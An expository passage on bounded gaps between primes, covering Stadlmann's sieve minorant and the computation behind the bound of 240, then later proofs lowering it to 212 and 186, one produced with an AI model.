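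A smaller function can avoid the missing cases. A prime minorant is a function ρ that is at most 1 at primes and at most 0 at all other numbers. In the Goldston–Pintz–Yıldırım sum, one replaces the number of primes P(n) by

R(n) = ρ(n + h₁) + ... + ρ(n + h_k).

If the weighted sum of R(n) − 1 is positive, then R(n) is greater than 1 for some n. Only primes contribute a positive amount to R(n), and each contributes at most 1, so at least two of the k numbers are prime. The sieve then needs distribution estimates only for ρ. The drawback is that the values of ρ add up to less than the number of primes.

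Glyn Harman developed a method for building such functions. *The number of primes in short intervals and numerical calculations* (2023) describes its use in the search for primes in short intervals. Baker and Harman used it in 1996 to find primes in intervals of length x^0.535 near x, and later lowered the exponent to 0.525 with Pintz. Stadlmann used the method to build a minorant in *On the mean square gap between primes* (2022). Baker and Irving were the first to apply it to bounded gaps, in *Bounded intervals containing many primes* (2015).

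### Buchstab's identity

Let ψ(n, y) be 1 if every prime factor of n is at least y, and 0 otherwise. A composite number between x and 2x has a prime factor no larger than (2x)^(1/2), so in this range ψ(n, (2x)^(1/2)) is essentially the prime indicator. Buchstab's identity relates two values of y. If y₁ < y₂, then

ψ(n, y₂) = ψ(n, y₁) − Σ ψ(n/p, p),

where the sum runs over the primes p that divide n and satisfy y₁ ≤ p < y₂. The term for p is 1 exactly when p is the smallest prime factor of n, so the identity removes each unwanted number once.

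For example, take the numbers from 50 to 100, with y₁ = 5 and y₂ = 10. Sixteen of them have no prime factor below 5. Four of these have smallest prime factor 5 (55, 65, 85 and 95), and two have smallest prime factor 7 (77 and 91). The remaining 16 − 4 − 2 = 10 numbers are the primes between 50 and 100.

One can apply the identity again to each term ψ(n/p, p). For n between 200 and 400, this gives

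prime indicator = ψ(n, 5) − Σ ψ(n/p, 5) + Σ ψ(n/(pq), q),

where p and q are primes with 5 ≤ q < p < 20 in the last sum. At n = 385 = 5 · 7 · 11, the three parts are 1, 3 and 2, and 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, as it should be for a composite number.

Now suppose we have no distribution estimate for the last sum. This sum is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total, and what remains is a minorant. Its value at 385 is −2. Leaving out the middle sum instead would give 385 the value 3, so the result would not be a minorant. Harman's sieve therefore applies the identity until every piece without a distribution estimate has a plus sign, and then discards those pieces.

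### Which products Proposition 2 discards

Stadlmann's Proposition 2 carries this out for any distribution estimates of a certain form. Three numbers describe what the estimates cover:

- ξ₁ for Type I: convolutions with a smooth sequence of length at least x^ξ₁
- ξ₂ for Type II: convolutions of two sequences, each with length between x^ξ₂ and x^(1−ξ₂)
- ξ₃ for Type III: convolutions with three smooth sequences that meet the earlier length conditions with γ = ξ₃

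The proposition requires five inequalities:

2ξ₁ + 3ξ₂ < 2, ξ₂ ≤ ξ₃, ξ₁ + 9ξ₂ < 4, 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ > 1, 17ξ₂ < 7.

The last one keeps ξ₂ below about 0.412.

The construction starts from numbers with no prime factor below z = x^(1−2ξ₂). To sift out the primes below z, one can take out prime factors one at a time. The Type II range runs from x^ξ₂ to x^(1−ξ₂), so its endpoints differ by a factor of z. Each step multiplies the product of the removed primes by less than z, so the product cannot skip over the range. If the product lands in the range, a Type II estimate applies. If it stays below x^ξ₂, the remaining factor is long and smooth, and a Type I estimate applies.

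The larger primes need more care. Write p_i = x^(α_i), with α₁ > α₂ > ... for the primes that the identity takes out. Stadlmann's 2023 paper goes through the cases for ξ₂ = 0.40481, and Proposition 2 follows the same steps:

| Exponents of the primes taken out | What the proof does |
|---|---|
| α₁ ≥ ξ₂ | applies Type II, with p₁ as one factor |
| α₁ < ξ₂, and α₁ + α₂ between ξ₂ and 1 − ξ₂ | applies Type II, with p₁p₂ as one factor |
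| α₁ + α₂ > 1 − ξ₂ and α₂ ≥ 1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ | n is a product of three primes; splits these further and applies Types I, II and III |
| α₁ + α₂ > 1 − ξ₂ and α₂ < 1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ | takes out a third prime, then exchanges roles and discards some products |
| α₁ + α₂ < ξ₂ | takes out two more primes, applies Type II if α₂ + α₃ + α₄ ≤ 1 − ξ₂, and discards the rest |

After the third prime comes out, the remaining sum counts products p₁p₂p₃p₄ and has a minus sign, so the proof cannot simply discard it. The exchange of roles deals with this by applying Buchstab's identity to the factor p₁. The indicator that p₁ is prime becomes the indicator that it has no prime factor below z, minus a sum over products p₅p₆. The two minus signs cancel, so the new sum over p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆ has a plus sign. The proof can control part of this sum and discard the rest.

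The result is

ρ(n) = (prime indicator of n) − D₁(n) − D₂(n),

where D₁ and D₂ count certain ways of writing n as a product of five primes, all larger than x^(1−2ξ₂).

- D₁(n) counts the ways to write n = p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅ with p₁ > p₂ > p₃ > p₄ and p₅ > p₄, where α₁ + α₂ < ξ₂ and α₂ + α₃ + α₄ > 1 − ξ₂.
- D₂(n) counts the ways to write n = p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆ with p₃ smaller than both p₂ and p₄, and p₅ < p₆, where α₂ + α₄ < ξ₂ and α₃ + α₄ + α₅ > 1 − ξ₂.

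If ξ₂ is at most 2/5, both counts are zero and ρ is the prime indicator itself. Stadlmann argues that each of the five primes would be larger than x^(1/5), so their product would be larger than x. However, n can be as large as 2x, so this argument doesn't exclude products between x and 2x. The other conditions exclude them, because two exponents above 1/5 add up to more than 2/5, but D₁ requires α₁ + α₂ < ξ₂ and D₂ requires α₂ + α₄ < ξ₂.

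### The lost share c₁

The values of ρ between x and 2x add up to about (1 − c₁) · x/log x, while there are about x/log x primes in that range. The lost share c₁ is the number of discarded products, counted with repetition, divided by the number of primes. By the prime number theorem, c₁ is the integral of 1/(α₁α₂α₃α₄α₅) over the exponents that D₁ allows, plus the corresponding integral for D₂.

This share is tiny when ξ₂ is just above 2/5. If ξ₂ = 2/5 + η, all five exponents are larger than 1/5 − 2η. Since they add up to 1, none can be larger than 1/5 + 8η, and only four can vary freely. The region of integration therefore has a volume of order η⁴, and Baker and Irving point out that the loss shrinks at the same rate.

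For long runs of primes, a small loss is worth accepting if it allows a higher level θ, because using a minorant changes the constant c in the bound on H_m from 2/θ to 2/(θ(1 − c₁)). Baker and Irving's minorant has level 1/2 + 16/659, or about 0.5243, compared with 0.5233 for the primes at the time. According to *Visiting early at prime times* (2024), their loss is at most 8 parts in a million. Stadlmann later raised the level from 0.525 to 0.5253 with a loss below 20 parts in a million.

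The condition ξ₂ ≤ ξ₃ kept Stadlmann from increasing ω much further. As δ tends to 0, her Type II estimate requires ξ₂ to be at least 32ω, while the Type III estimate works for ξ₃ up to (4 − 28ω)/9. These limits are equal, at about 0.405, when ω = 1/79. For larger ω, the proof would have to discard many products of three primes, and the lost share would jump. She therefore chose ω = 0.01265, just below 1/79.

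### Counting to 24

The new argument requires a lower bound on ρ, which neither of these earlier arguments needed. Proposition 2 gives ρ(n) ≥ −c₂, where c₂ = 0 if ξ₂ ≤ 2/5 and c₂ = 24 otherwise.

The number 24 comes from counting how often one n can appear in D₁ and D₂. Suppose n is a product of five distinct primes. In D₁, p₄ must be the smallest of the five. Any of the other four can be p₅, and the order p₁ > p₂ > p₃ then fixes the remaining three. So D₁ counts n at most 4 times.

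In D₂, there are 10 ways to choose which three of the five primes are p₂, p₃ and p₄. The smallest of the three must be p₃, but the other two can be p₂ and p₄ in either order, which doubles the count. The remaining two primes are p₅ and p₆, in a fixed order. So D₂ counts n at most 20 times, and ρ(n) is at least −4 − 20 = −24.

The conditions on the exponents can make the count smaller, but its maximum is 24. If ξ₂ is above 2/5 and five distinct primes are all close enough to x^(1/5), all 24 arrangements satisfy the conditions.

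### The clash with the epsilon enlargement

The epsilon enlargement splits the divisor sum inside the weight into a + b and leaves out the b² term, which is safe as long as the sieve counts primes. But if ρ(n + h_i) is −24, the omitted term is −24b², so leaving it out would raise the sum and the proof would no longer have a lower bound.

Stadlmann replaces the term by its worst possible value. Since ρ is at least −c₂,

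(a + b)² ρ ≥ (a² + 2ab) ρ − c₂b².

The last term no longer contains ρ, so estimating it requires no information about primes in progressions. It only requires counting integers in progressions, as for the total weight, and this still works for the larger moduli. The method is crude because the inequality subtracts c₂b² at every n, although ρ is negative only at rare products of five primes.

Proposition 1 turns this into a condition on integrals. In the simplest case, the coordinates of each point in the sieve region sum to at most A + ε, with caps on the large coordinates. For a symmetric function F on the region, I and J are the same integrals as in the epsilon enlargement, with J restricted to the points where t₁ + ... + t_{k−1} ≤ A − ε. K is a new integral, of F² over the part of the region where t₁ + ... + t_{k−1} > A − ε.

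The general version allows several layers with different values of A and different caps.

The function ρ must satisfy four conditions. It lies between −c₂ and the prime indicator. It is evenly spread over progressions for all the moduli that the region produces. Its values between x and 2x add up to (1 − c₁ + o(1)) · x/log x, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0. Finally, wherever ρ(n) is not zero, all prime factors of n are larger than x^β, for some β above the cap on a single coordinate. If there is an F with

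(k(1 − c₁)J − kc₂K)/I > 1,

then H1 ≤ H(k).

The condition on prime factors ensures that 1 is the only divisor of n + h_i that contributes to the weight wherever ρ(n + h_i) is nonzero. This is automatic when n + h_i is prime. When ρ includes products of five primes, the cap on a single coordinate must be below 1 − 2ξ₂, which is less than 1/5. The cap of 0.15 in the region for 240 would satisfy this.

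The penalty is a much greater obstacle. For k = 49 and c₂ = 24, the factor in front of K is 49 · 24 = 1,176. Even if K were a thousandth of I, the penalty would lower the left-hand side by more than 1. With 49 coordinates, most of the region's volume lies near its outer boundary, so K is small only if F is very small there. Setting ε = 0 makes K zero, but then the proof loses the benefit of the enlargement.

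### The values used for 240

Stadlmann takes ξ₁ = 0.38 and ξ₂ = ξ₃ = 0.4. These values satisfy all five inequalities of Proposition 2, with equality in ξ₂ ≤ ξ₃. The tightest of the four strict inequalities is ξ₁ + 9ξ₂ = 3.98 < 4. Since ξ₂ = 2/5, the proof discards nothing. The function ρ is the prime indicator, c₁ and c₂ are both 0, and K drops out of the criterion.

Raising ξ₂ above 2/5 would gain little. With δ = 0.028, the Type II estimates reach 2/5 for ω up to about 0.0032. A larger ξ₂ would raise this limit on ω only to about 0.0034, because ξ₁ + 9ξ₂ would reach 4 there. The lost share c₁ would grow gradually from 0, but c₂ would jump from 0 to 24.

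For the bound of 240, it therefore remains to find a function F of 49 variables with 49J/I > 1.

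## How was the final inequality computed in 49 variables?

Stadlmann searches for F among the combinations

F = a₁G₁ + ... + a_mG_m

of a fixed list of symmetric polynomials G₁, ..., G_m, each replaced by zero outside the sieve region. Both I and J are quadratic in F, so for such a combination they depend only on the coefficients and on two tables of numbers:

I = Σ a_i a_j (M₁)_ij and 49J = Σ a_i a_j (M₂)_ij,

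where i and j run from 1 to m. The entry (M₁)_ij is the integral of G_iG_j over the region. For (M₂)_ij, one integrates G_i and G_j separately over the last coordinate, multiplies the two results, integrates over the other 48 coordinates and multiplies by 49.

Once the two matrices are complete, the task is to choose m numbers that make the ratio 49J/I as large as possible. At the maximum, the derivative of the ratio with respect to each a_i is zero, which gives

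M₂a = λM₁a,

where a is the vector of coefficients and λ is the value of the ratio. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. The largest λ that solves it is the best ratio the list allows. Maynard and Polymath found their functions in the same way.

### Two functions on a triangle

For a small example, take k = 2 and the triangle t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1, with G₁ = 1 and G₂ = 1 − t₁ − t₂. Integrating over t₂ gives 1 − t₁ for G₁ and (1 − t₁)²/2 for G₂. The matrices are symmetric, so each has three different entries:

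| Functions | Entry of M₁ | Entry of M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ and G₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| G₁ and G₂ | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| G₂ and G₂ | 1/12 | 1/10 |

On its own, G₁ gives the ratio 4/3 and G₂ gives 6/5. For a combination of the two, λ must satisfy

(2/3 − λ/2)(1/10 − λ/12) = (1/4 − λ/6)²,

which simplifies to 10λ² − 16λ + 3 = 0. The larger root is (8 + √34)/10, or about 1.38310, and the corresponding function is roughly 1 + 1.277(1 − t₁ − t₂). The combination therefore does better than either function alone. It also comes close to the best ratio that Polymath found for k = 2, which is 1.38593.

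### Searching with decimals, checking with fractions

The best coefficient in this example, about 1.277, is irrational, but a proof can use a nearby rational number instead. Rounding it to 5/4 gives a ratio of exactly 278/201, or about 1.38308. This is only about 0.00001 below the maximum, because the ratio changes very little near there.

Stadlmann's proof uses the same idea. She computes the matrix entries exactly, uses ordinary decimal arithmetic to find an approximate eigenvector, and replaces its coefficients with nearby fractions. She then computes the ratio for these fractions exactly. If the ratio is greater than 1, the inequality holds even though the eigenvector was only approximate.

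Trefethen, in *Prime Gaps and Numerical Eigenvalues*, describes the earlier bound of 246 as an example of this approach. He learned from Maynard that the bound follows if a certain 1,780 × 1,780 matrix has an eigenvalue above 4. Tracking rounding errors through a computation often gives error bounds too weak to be useful, so it is better to compute first and verify the answer afterwards. For example, if A is a symmetric matrix and x is a vector of length 1 such that Ax − λx has length less than r, then A has an eigenvalue within r of λ.

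The exact check only works if the matrix entries are right, and Stadlmann warns that even minor errors quickly lead to incorrect results. One likely reason is that polynomials in a long list can nearly cancel when combined, and Stadlmann's lists contain hundreds of functions of 49 variables. For example, in one variable, the functions 1, t, t², ..., t⁹ on the interval from 0 to 1 give a matrix M₁ with entries 1/(i + j − 1), the Hilbert matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue is about 10^(−13). Errors of that size in the entries can make the computed value of I zero or negative for some F, which makes the ratio meaningless.

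The entries can be written exactly as fractions because all the parameters of her region are fractions. Charton and colleagues prove this for regions of the same kind by cutting each region into finitely many pieces with flat faces, on which the integral of a polynomial with rational coefficients is a rational number. Their proof does not show how to compute the entries in a reasonable time.

### The region and its parameters

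Polymath could use a simple formula. On the simplex t₁ + ... + t_k ≤ 1, the integral of

(1 − t₁ − ... − t_k)^b · t₁^e₁ ··· t_k^e_k

is b! e₁! ··· e_k! / (k + b + e₁ + ... + e_k)!. With k = 2, b = 2 and the other exponents zero, this is 2!/4! = 1/12, the last entry of M₁ in the example. The epsilon enlargement only changes the size of the simplex, so the formula still works after rescaling and expanding some powers.

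Stadlmann's region also limits the combined size of the large coordinates, and the formula no longer applies. She chose these values for the proof of 240:

| Parameter | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.028 | coordinates above δ count as large |
| A₁ | 0.253 | moduli go up to x^0.506 |
| ε | 0.0075 | all 49 coordinates sum to less than 0.2605; in J, the other 48 sum to at most 0.2455 |
| B₁,₁ and B₁,₂ | 0.15 | cap on the sum of one or two large coordinates |
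| B₁,ₘ for m ≥ 3 | 0.17 | cap on the sum of three or more large coordinates |
| ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃ | 0.38, 0.4, 0.4 | ranges of the Type I, II and III estimates |

The paper's introduction outlines a version in which the caps apply only where the coordinates sum to more than 1/4. The computation for 240 uses a single layer, so the caps apply everywhere. For example, a point with one coordinate equal to 0.2 and the rest 0 lies in the simplex that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows, but not in the region for 240.

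The caps also complicate the inner integral in J. Suppose the first 48 coordinates sum to 0.2 and exactly two of them are large, 0.07 and 0.06. The limit on the total would allow a last coordinate of up to 0.0605. But above 0.028 it would count as a third large coordinate, and the cap of 0.17 on the sum of the three restricts it to at most 0.04. The upper end of the inner integral therefore has different formulas in different parts of the region.

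Stadlmann found that Mathematica could not do these integrals directly. Even for low-degree polynomials in 10 variables, a computation could take ten minutes or more, and the time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Part of the difficulty is that integrating over one coordinate at a time raises the degree of the polynomial at each step, because of the condition on the sum, and the number of different polynomials soon becomes unmanageable.

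### Replacing integrals by lists of coefficients

Stadlmann's method starts by separating the small coordinates from the large ones. At most six coordinates can be large, because seven would sum to more than 7 · 0.028 = 0.196, which is over the cap. There are about 16 million ways to choose which coordinates are large, but F is symmetric, so only the number of large coordinates matters, which leaves seven cases, from zero to six.

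The building blocks are two sets in k variables:

- T_s(k), where every coordinate is between 0 and δ and the sum is at most 1
- T_b(k), where every coordinate is between δ and 1 and the sum is at most 1

Here k can be any number of variables, and limits other than 1 can be handled by rescaling. The integral of t₁^e₁ ··· t_k^e_k (1 − t₁ − ... − t_k)^b over either set is a polynomial in δ of degree at most k + b + e₁ + ... + e_k. Its coefficients change only when the whole-number part of 1/δ changes, so a computer can store the integral as a few lists of coefficients.

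The area of T_s(2) is a simple case. The set is a square with side δ, cut off by the line t₁ + t₂ = 1, and its area S(δ) is

- δ² if δ ≤ 1/2, when the line misses the square
- −1/2 + 2δ − δ² if 1/2 ≤ δ ≤ 1, when the line cuts off a corner
- 1/2 if δ ≥ 1, when the whole triangle remains.

From these three formulas, one can find the integral of 1 − t₁ − t₂ over T_s(2). Stadlmann's trick is to write the factor 1 − t₁ − t₂ as an integral of 1 over a new variable s, from 0 to 1 − t₁ − t₂. Now fix s first. The remaining condition is t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 − s, and dividing both coordinates by v = 1 − s turns this into t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 again, with δ/v in place of δ. The area changes by a factor v², so the integral is

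∫ v² S(δ/v) dv, with v running from 0 to 1.

For δ ≤ 1/2, it has three parts:

| Range of v | v² S(δ/v) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2δ to 1 | δ² | δ² − 2δ³ |
| δ to 2δ | −v²/2 + 2δv − δ² | 5δ³/6 |
| 0 to δ | v²/2 | δ³/6 |

The total is δ² − δ³, which is correct because the average of t₁ + t₂ over the square is δ, so the integral is δ²(1 − δ). The calculation only integrates powers of v between multiples of δ, or up to 1, so a program can compute the new coefficients directly from the old ones. Stadlmann uses a similar trick to remove powers of a coordinate. She then obtains the coefficients for T_s(k) from those for T_s(k − 1) and T_b(k − 1).

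### Putting small and large coordinates together

Now suppose that some coordinates are large and have sum U, and that all the coordinates together may sum to at most A. The small ones can then sum to at most R = A − U, so they fill a copy of T_s scaled by R. Integrating over them gives a sum of terms of the form

C_i · δ^i · R^(p−i),

where the C_i are stored coefficients and p is the number of small coordinates plus the degree of the polynomial in them. Each power of R is a power of A − U, which is exactly the kind of factor that the integrals over T_b already include. So the coefficients for T_b, called D_j, take care of the large coordinates. The whole integral has the form

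Σ C_i X_ij D_j,

which is a matrix X multiplied by one list of coefficients on each side.

With two variables and A = 1, one can check the pieces by hand. For δ ≤ 1/2, the part of the triangle where both coordinates are small has area δ². The part where both are large has area (1 − 2δ)²/2. Each of the two parts with one small and one large coordinate has area δ − 3δ²/2. The four areas add up to 1/2, the area of the triangle.

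In the region for 240, R lies between 0.0905 and 0.2605, depending on the large coordinates, so the whole-number part of R/δ ranges from 3 to 9. The program has to switch between the lists of coefficients for these values. For products of two polynomials of degree 21 in 49 variables, the polynomials in δ can have degree up to 49 + 42 = 91. The caps and the different cut-off in J require further divisions of the region, which the paper only outlines.

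The program does no integration, only recursion and matrix multiplication. Stadlmann writes that it can still take days to compute all the entries for degrees up to 21. It also needs a lot of memory because she designed it for speed. The paper does not include the program, but she promises to upload it once she has added comments to make it readable.

For k = 49, Stadlmann found coefficients for which the ratio is greater than 1, which proves the bound of 240. She does not give the coefficients or say how far the ratio exceeds 1. Polymath's ratio for the bound of 246 was about 0.1 percent above its threshold.

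### Degree 21 against degree 27

Stadlmann used the same kind of list of functions as Polymath. Each function is a power of 1 − (t₁ + ... + t_k), up to a change of scale, multiplied by a symmetric polynomial with only even exponents. (She writes the second factor as p(t₁, ..., t_k)², which probably means p(t₁², ..., t_k²).) Polymath found that leaving out odd exponents saved much time and lowered the ratio by only a few thousandths, though they did not understand why the ratio fell so little.

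The table compares her computation with Polymath's, with all ratios scaled so that the threshold is 4. The degree determines the number of functions if one counts every function with even exponents.

| k | Bound | Region | Highest degree | Functions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 270 | simplex | 23 | 1,236 | 4.00238 |
| 51 | 252 | simplex with ε = 1/50 | 22 | 1,041 | 4.00156 |
| 50 | 246 | simplex with ε = 1/25 | 25 | 1,780 | 4.00124 |
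| 50 | 246 | simplex with ε = 1/25 | 27 | 2,526 | 4.0043 |
| 49 | 240 | Stadlmann's | 21 | 846 | above 4 |

The introduction of Stadlmann's paper gives the highest degree as 21, but its section on the integrals says 19, which would mean only 568 functions. The usual comparison with Polymath's 27 slightly overstates the difference, because degree 25 was already enough for 246. The matrix Trefethen mentions is the right size for degree 25. Stadlmann still proved a stronger result with fewer than half as many functions.

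Since a longer list cannot lower the best ratio, she expected a larger computation to give a better bound. On the simplex, Polymath's ratios fall by about 0.017 each time k drops by one near k = 50, so their method would have given roughly 3.987 for k = 49, even at degree 27. The new region made up for that shortfall and for any loss from using a lower degree.

But a higher degree alone would probably not have helped her much. Going from degree 25 to 27 raised Polymath's ratio by only 0.003. Earlier increases in degree probably raised it more, but going from 21 to 27 might still raise it only about as much as reducing k by one lowers it.

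Lewulis gives a further reason to think that better functions alone would not have been enough. Instead of polynomials of high degree, he uses

F = Q(1 + ε − t₁ − ... − t_k) / ((1 + at₁) ··· (1 + at_k)),

where Q is a polynomial in one variable and a is a positive number. Because the denominator is a product, the Laplace transform reduces the integrals over k variables to integrals over one, which a computer can evaluate with guaranteed error bounds. On the simplex with k = 50, a Q of degree at most 4, with just five coefficients, gives 3.93707, slightly more than Polymath's 3.93586. For k = 53, it raises the ratio from 3.98621 to 3.99017, which is still below 4. His formulas rely on a region limited only by the sum of the coordinates, so they do not apply directly to one with caps.

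The shape of the region, which Stadlmann had kept simple, offered more room for improvement. Charton and colleagues reached k = 45 by optimising the region's parameters while keeping the highest degree at 21.

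## How did later proofs get from 240 to 212 and 186?

In early September 2026, two further proofs lowered k, the number of integers in the tuple, from 49 to 45 and then to 40. The narrowest admissible tuples of 45 and 40 integers have widths 212 and 186. Charton and colleagues at the AI company Axiom Math reached 212 by choosing better parameters for Stadlmann's region. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* reaches 186 by using a different kind of region, in a proof by the model GPT-6 Astra.

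A smaller k makes the final inequality harder to satisfy. The proof needs a ratio above 4, but on the simplex that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows, the ratio is at most k log k/(k − 1). This limit is 3.973 for k = 49, 3.893 for k = 45 and 3.783 for k = 40. Changes to the region therefore have to raise the ratio by at least 0.027 for the bound of 240, 0.107 for 212 and 0.217 for 186.

### Longer moduli for 212

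In the proof of 240, the moduli go up to x^(1/2+2ω) with ω = 0.003, and a coordinate counts as large if it is above δ = 0.028. Charton and colleagues take ω = 0.007 and δ = 0.0164, so their moduli go up to x^0.514 instead of x^0.506.

The Type IIc estimate limits both numbers at once. It has to work for convolutions with γ = 2/5, and there its condition 4γ > 1 + 48ω + 16δ becomes

3ω + δ < 0.0375.

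The left-hand side is 0.037 with Stadlmann's values and 0.0374 with the new ones. The new proof therefore gets its larger ω mostly by using a smaller δ, and only slightly by moving closer to the limit.

A smaller δ has a cost, because more coordinates count as large and the caps apply to all of them. A point can now have up to 13 large coordinates, compared with six in the proof of 240. To make up for this, Charton and colleagues let the cap rise with the number of large coordinates:

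| Large coordinates in a point | Cap on their sum, proof of 240 | Cap on their sum, proof of 212 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.1554 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.1588 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.1966 |
| 10 or more | – | 0.2162 |

(One passage of the paper, which is a preliminary draft, still mentions only two caps, left over from an earlier choice of parameters. The main table and the appendix use the rising sequence.)

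### Checking every configuration

These caps make the packing conditions much harder to check. Each modulus comes from two points, so the exponents of its rough factors can now total as much as 0.4324, compared with 0.34 before. In the proof of 240, the rough factors all fit into one group for every estimate except Type IIc. With the new caps, they still fit into one group for Type IIa, but the other estimates require dividing them among several groups.

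The cap for one large coordinate shows how the limits arise. Suppose that each of the two points has one large coordinate and that both rough factors are primes. For γ = 0.4 and a modulus near x^0.514, the Type IIc groups have these capacities:

- 0.3112 for d₁
- 0.086 for u
- 0.0444 for v
- 0.056 for r/d₁

A prime near x^0.155 fits only into d₁, so both primes have to go there. The cap can therefore be at most 0.1556, half of 0.3112, and the proof uses 0.1554.

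Stadlmann had restated the estimates in terms of the divisors that their proofs use. Charton and colleagues keep the exact sizes of these divisors throughout the packing argument. Stadlmann checked Type IIc by hand, using the smallest capacities of d₁ and u together. The new check treats each combination of γ and modulus size separately, which leaves more room.

The exponents vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible lists. A program treats them as a polytope, a region with flat faces, in up to 26 dimensions. It cuts the polytope into pieces and, for each piece, finds one way of dividing the factors into groups that works throughout that piece.

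To prove this for a piece, the program multiplies the inequalities that define the piece by suitable non-negative fractions and adds them up to get the inequality that the group requires. For example, adding y₁ ≤ 0.1554 and y₂ ≤ 0.1554 gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.3108, which proves that both primes fit into d₁.

If each of the two points has between 1 and 13 large coordinates, there are 91 possible pairs of counts, ignoring order. Checking five packing conditions for each pair gives 455 cases, and the program verified all of them in exact arithmetic. The cases in which one point has no large coordinates follow from these.

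### Moduli just below x^(1/2)

The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli up to x^(1/2)/(log x)^C, where C is a constant, and the packing conditions cover moduli from x^(1/2) upwards, which leaves a narrow gap. For a modulus x^(1/2+2ω₀), the capacity for r/d₁ is 8ω₀, which is negative in the gap. Leaving that group empty does not help, because the construction of d₁ also requires the capacity to be non-negative. Charton and colleagues point out that the printed version of Stadlmann's condition D allows this negative capacity.

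They therefore divide the moduli into four ranges: those that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers, those in the gap, those equal to x^(1/2), and those above it. For the gap, they use a small reserve in the packing conditions. The stated capacities are slightly smaller than the true ones, by amounts that depend on a fixed number ε = 10^(−10). For a modulus x^(1/2−κ), the true capacity for r/d₁ is

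0.55ε − 4κ.

This is non-negative as long as κ is at most about 1.4 × 10^(−11). In the gap, κ is at most C log log x/log x, which tends to 0 as x grows. So for large enough x, a division into groups that works at x^(1/2) works throughout the gap. Even if C were 1, x would have to be about 900 billion digits long, but a proof about infinitely many primes can use x that large.

### The ratio for k = 45

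Charton and colleagues look for F among the same kind of symmetric polynomials as Stadlmann, again up to degree 21. Their best choice gives

45J/I = 4.00438...

after rescaling the coordinates so that the threshold is 4. In other words, the weighted average number of primes among the 45 shifted numbers is about 1.0011. They computed the ratio in exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result.

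The parameters came from a long series of numerical experiments on a distributed computing cluster. The paper does not give the number of machines or the running time.

### A different region for 186

The 186 paper is dated 30 August, and OpenAI released it on 3 September, the same day as the 212 paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) mentioned both results in a post that day. Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the work began on 15 August. The bound first went from 246 to 240 and then fairly quickly to 188. The last step, to 186, lowered k from 41 to 40 and took the most work.

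The proof keeps the basic form of the epsilon enlargement, which splits the divisor sum in the weight into a + b when n + h_i is prime. The smaller products of divisors go in a, and the b² term is dropped from (a + b)².

In OpenAI's proof, the product of all 40 divisors can be as large as x^0.2743. The products in a involve the other 39 divisors and go up to x^0.2499. The sizes in the earlier proofs were smaller:

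| Proof | Products in the whole weight | Products in a | Moduli in a² + 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath, 246 | x^0.26 | x^0.24 | x^0.5 |
| Stadlmann, 240 | x^0.2605 | x^0.2455 | x^0.506 |
| Charton and colleagues, 212 | x^0.265 | x^0.249 | x^0.514 |
| OpenAI, 186 | x^0.2743 | x^0.2499 | x^0.5242 |

The exponent 0.2499 is just below 1/4, so the moduli in a² stay below x^(1/2) and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers them. The product ab needs newer estimates because its moduli go up to x^0.5242. The total weight has moduli up to x^0.5486, but these cause no difficulty because the total weight involves no primes.

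For the moduli above x^(1/2), OpenAI uses three estimates for the primes. They require increasingly strong forms of dense divisibility, the condition that a modulus has divisors close to any given size:

| Moduli | Condition | Upper limit on the exponent as δ tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| singly x^δ-densely divisible | 108ω + 30δ < 1 | about 0.5185 |
| doubly x^δ-densely divisible | 280ω + 80δ < 3 | about 0.5214 |
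| triply x^δ-densely divisible | 240ω + 80δ < 3 | 0.525 |

The estimates for singly and doubly densely divisible moduli come from Polymath. The estimate for triply densely divisible moduli is based on Stadlmann's 2025 estimate for smooth moduli. She had indicated that her proof also works for triply densely divisible moduli, and OpenAI supplies the details.

In 2014 Polymath already had estimates for densely divisible moduli, but used them in the sieve only for smooth moduli. It suggested using dense divisibility to enlarge the region, but noted that the integrals would be difficult to compute for k near 50.

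### Pairing the conditions on two products

Each modulus in ab comes from two products of divisors, D from the whole weight and E from a. Apart from a negligible factor, the modulus is Q, the least common multiple of D and E. The distribution estimate requires Q to be triply densely divisible, but the allowed values of D and E in the sieve have to be chosen separately.

OpenAI starts from a test that Sarajian and Weingartner proved. A squarefree number Q is triply y-densely divisible if every prime factor p of Q above y satisfies

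p³ ≤ y · (the product of the prime factors of Q smaller than p).

For example, suppose Q is near x^0.524, y is negligible, and the largest prime factor of Q is p = x^u. The test requires 3u ≤ 0.524 − u for this prime, so p can be as large as x^0.131. Smoothness would instead require every prime factor to be below y.

The proof divides the factor p³ between D and E. Choose two increasing functions f and g with f(p)g(p) = p³, and write D(p) for the product of those prime factors of D that are at least p. Define E(p) and Q(p) in the same way. Then require

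f(p) · D(p) ≤ K for every prime factor p > y of D,

g(p) · E(p) ≤ L for every prime factor p > y of E,

where KL ≤ Xy. There are also two minor conditions: g(p) ≤ L for the first group of primes, and f(p) ≤ K for the second.

Now let Q be larger than X, and let p be any prime factor of Q above y. Both displayed inequalities hold for this p, even if it divides only one of D and E. For example, suppose that p divides D but not E. If q is the next prime factor of E above p, then E(p) = E(q) and g(p) ≤ g(q), so the inequality for q gives the one for p. If there is no such q, then E(p) = 1 and the minor condition is enough. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

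p³ · D(p) · E(p) ≤ KL ≤ Xy < Qy.

Since Q(p) is at most D(p)E(p), it follows that p³ < y · Q/Q(p). The quotient Q/Q(p) is the product of the prime factors of Q smaller than p, so Q passes the test.

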